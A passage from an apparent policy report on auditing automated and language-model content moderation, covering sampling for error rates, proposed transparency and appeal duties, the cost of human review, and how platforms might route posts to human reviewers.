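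A random sample also includes authors who never learned of the restriction, as long as the platform's list contains every restriction. If the list contained only removals, the audit would miss every demotion. Auditors could test the list by publishing posts from their own accounts, as The Markup did on Instagram, and checking whether the list includes the restrictions they detect.

Estimating error rates for each language requires larger samples. If 1% of restricted posts were in Danish, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten Danish posts, and the margin of error for Danish could be around 30 percentage points. Checking 1,000 posts in each of 24 languages would take 2,000 hours, about a third of the time needed to review the appeals on the hypothetical platform.

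A larger sample cannot correct the auditors' mistakes. If they misjudged one post in ten in each direction, they would put the invented platform's error rate at about 38%. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the problem is worse if the auditors share the platform's rulebook and training, because they may then misread a policy the same way the system does. Having two outsiders judge each post separately would at least reveal which cases reasonable people disagree on.

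To find violations that the platform missed, auditors would need to sample posts that are still up as well as restricted ones. On the hypothetical platform, only about one in 1,000 of the posts still up breaks a rule, so that sample would have to be much larger than the sample of restricted posts.

### Proposed duties

EFF, the Oversight Board and Ranking Digital Rights have each proposed duties for automated moderation. Ranking Digital Rights scores technology companies on the policies they disclose. The proposals overlap but leave some gaps, particularly for posts that a platform demotes but does not remove.

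The Board wants companies to consult human rights experts early in the design of new systems. It also wants continual checks of how well the systems work for the people most at risk. When Meta announced its move to language models in March 2026, the Board's co-chairs asked it to publish the results of its tests and "red-teaming", which means deliberately trying to make a system fail (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). They wanted the results to show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They also called for regular audits of actual performance, because tests before release can't account for later changes in slang, events and the model itself.

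EFF similarly recommends regular audits for bias, with particular attention to vulnerable communities, conflict zones and languages with little training data. The Board warns against relying on English tests or on averages dominated by English. If 90% of the posts in a test were in English, a model that judged 95% of those correctly but only 60% of the rest would still have an overall accuracy of 91.5%. Neither organisation sets a maximum error rate, so a platform could publish a poor result for one language and keep using the model for that language.

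EFF wants platforms to disclose when and how they use automation, and the Board wants users to know whether a person or software made each decision. Neither explicitly asks platforms to publish the policy instructions in a model's prompt. But these instructions can decide whether a post stays up, as the two hate speech policies in *Alignment Inertia* showed. If a platform's public rules allow quoted slurs but its prompt includes "When in doubt, remove", users have not seen the rule the model applies. A platform should publish these instructions and each change to them.

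Platforms can object that publishing prompts helps people evade the rules. This is a good reason to withhold a list of code words used by drug dealers, but not the definition of hate speech, which users need to follow the rule.

For appeals, EFF wants people to make the decisions promptly and users to be able to provide context. The Ranking Digital Rights' *G6(b). Process for content moderation appeals* indicator asks 11 questions about what a company discloses, including:

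- whether it notifies affected users, and how quickly
- whether at least one person who took no part in the original decision reviews the appeal
- what role automation plays in the review
- whether it considers new information from the user
- whether it publishes evidence that it is dealing with appeals.

The indicator covers any step that restricts a post's visibility, including demotion, while EFF's recommendation mentions only wrongly removed posts. But the question about an uninvolved person is too easy to satisfy when software made the first decision, because any employee would qualify, even one who approved the model's recommendation after a few seconds. Because the indicator scores disclosure, a company could also score well by clearly describing a process that corrects few mistakes.

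### Should a person review every decision?

EFF recommends that automated tools "help, not replace" human moderators. For instance, software could find and prioritise posts while people interpret context and handle sensitive cases. On the strictest reading, the recommendation would require a person to approve every restriction.

Human review of the 1.6 billion decisions that platforms called fully automated would take about 27 million hours at one minute each. That is six months' work for about 34,000 full-time reviewers and would cost roughly €550 million at an assumed €20 an hour. At five minutes each, it would take 170,000 reviewers and cost about €2.7 billion. EFF acknowledges that automation can spare people from repeatedly viewing disturbing material for low pay.

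Platforms are moving in the opposite direction. Agarwal and colleagues describe a system in which software decides nearly every case unless the law requires human involvement, and people mostly measure the results. In November 2026, Meta employees told The Guardian that mass layoffs had severely affected the staff who review posts, according to an extract in WorldbyStorm (2026), in *AI social media content moderation. What could possibly go wrong?*

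Human approval also achieves little if reviewers defer to the model, a tendency known as automation bias. If reviewers on the invented platform corrected only one in ten of the model's mistakes, they would spend about 116,000 hours on review and still leave 445,500 wrong restrictions in place. Precision would rise from 65% to 67%.

Meta's claim that its models make 13% fewer errors than people is a stronger objection. If it is true, replacing the models with people across the board would increase the number of mistakes. But people can be worse on average and still better at some kinds of post, as in this invented example:

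| | Model's mistakes | People's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 850 ordinary posts | 27 | 60 |
| 150 difficult posts | 60 | 40 |
| All 1,000 posts | 87 | 100 |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall than people do. If the platform left the ordinary posts to the model and sent the difficult ones to people, there would be only 67 mistakes, fewer than either would make alone. To show whether people should review some decisions, Meta would therefore have to publish results for separate kinds of post, such as satire and quoted slurs, and not just an average.

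### Choosing which decisions people review

A platform that cannot review everything has to choose. In its October 2026 call for comments on language models, the Oversight Board asked how platforms should route posts to human reviewers. The main options are:

| What people review | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision | Software alone never restricts a post | Cost, delay and deference to the model |
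| Decisions that would do the most harm if wrong | Protects the authors and subjects with the most to lose | Leaves many smaller mistakes |
| Decisions about which the model is unsure | Directs effort to likely mistakes | Misses confident mistakes |
| A random sample | Measures errors of every kind | Corrects only the mistakes in the sample |

If a platform chooses cases for human review by severity, the outcome depends on what it counts as severe. The Oversight Board reports that Meta's classifiers assess how likely a violation is, how serious it would be and how fast the post is spreading. These factors measure the harm of leaving a post up. To protect authors, a platform would also have to consider the harm of a mistaken restriction, which is high for account bans and for the removal of evidence of war crimes. In a case about a strike at Gaza's Al-Shifa hospital, Meta's software removed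 a video and then rejected the user's appeal, both without human review. A rule that sent footage of public importance to a human reviewer would have ensured that a person saw the video.

Having people review the decisions a model is least confident about works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In Wang and Song's test, reviewing only the decisions on which MiniMax M3.1 Flash was less than 90% confident would have caught at most 16% of its mistakes. Disagreement between two models may be a better sign of error, though it would miss mistakes that both make.

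Platforms can also send posts to human review when they are of a kind the software is known to misjudge. After Instagram's software removed a post about breast cancer symptoms, Meta improved its ability to recognise such posts. Over 30 days in early 2023, the improved software sent 2,500 posts to human review that it would previously have removed. But Meta made the change only after the Oversight Board had examined a mistake, so this method can't protect users from errors that nobody has noticed.

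Random review can find those errors, but it improves moderation only if the platform acts on the results. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5–10% of draft decisions for a quality check. The checks had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back. A platform would need to trace each error in the sample to the prompt, model or threshold that caused it, then correct that cause.

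The best arrangement has people decide the cases where a mistake would do the most harm and those on which models disagree, and review an independent random sample of the rest. The sample is especially important for demotions, because platforms treat them as minor and are otherwise unlikely to send them to a person.

### Platforms' objections to outside scrutiny

According to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, platforms have often refused to provide details of their automation or made misleading statements about it, and their staff often tell critics that they "just don't understand" how platforms operate. The staff are partly right, since a critic who mistakes a reversal rate for an error rate will draw the wrong conclusion. Outsiders would make fewer such mistakes if platforms defined their figures and published the methods behind them.

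Platforms can also argue that candour puts them at a disadvantage, because a company that admitted to a 35% error rate would look worse than a rival that measured itself leniently and reported 4%. This is a reasonable objection to voluntary reporting. The solution is to have the same auditors check every large platform using the same definitions. Tessa and colleagues recommend stricter validation of database entries, which would help with simpler problems. For example, the Commission could automatically query a platform that reported millions of instant decisions as manual.

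Privacy and trade secrets are good reasons not to publish restricted posts or complete prompts, but they do not prevent a confidential audit. The Oversight Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's deployment of its language-model system and will use what it learned in its coming guidance for the industry. Meta can therefore show the system to outsiders without publishing it. However, the Board depends on Meta's funding, and other platforms have no such body, so a regulator would have to appoint auditors for them.
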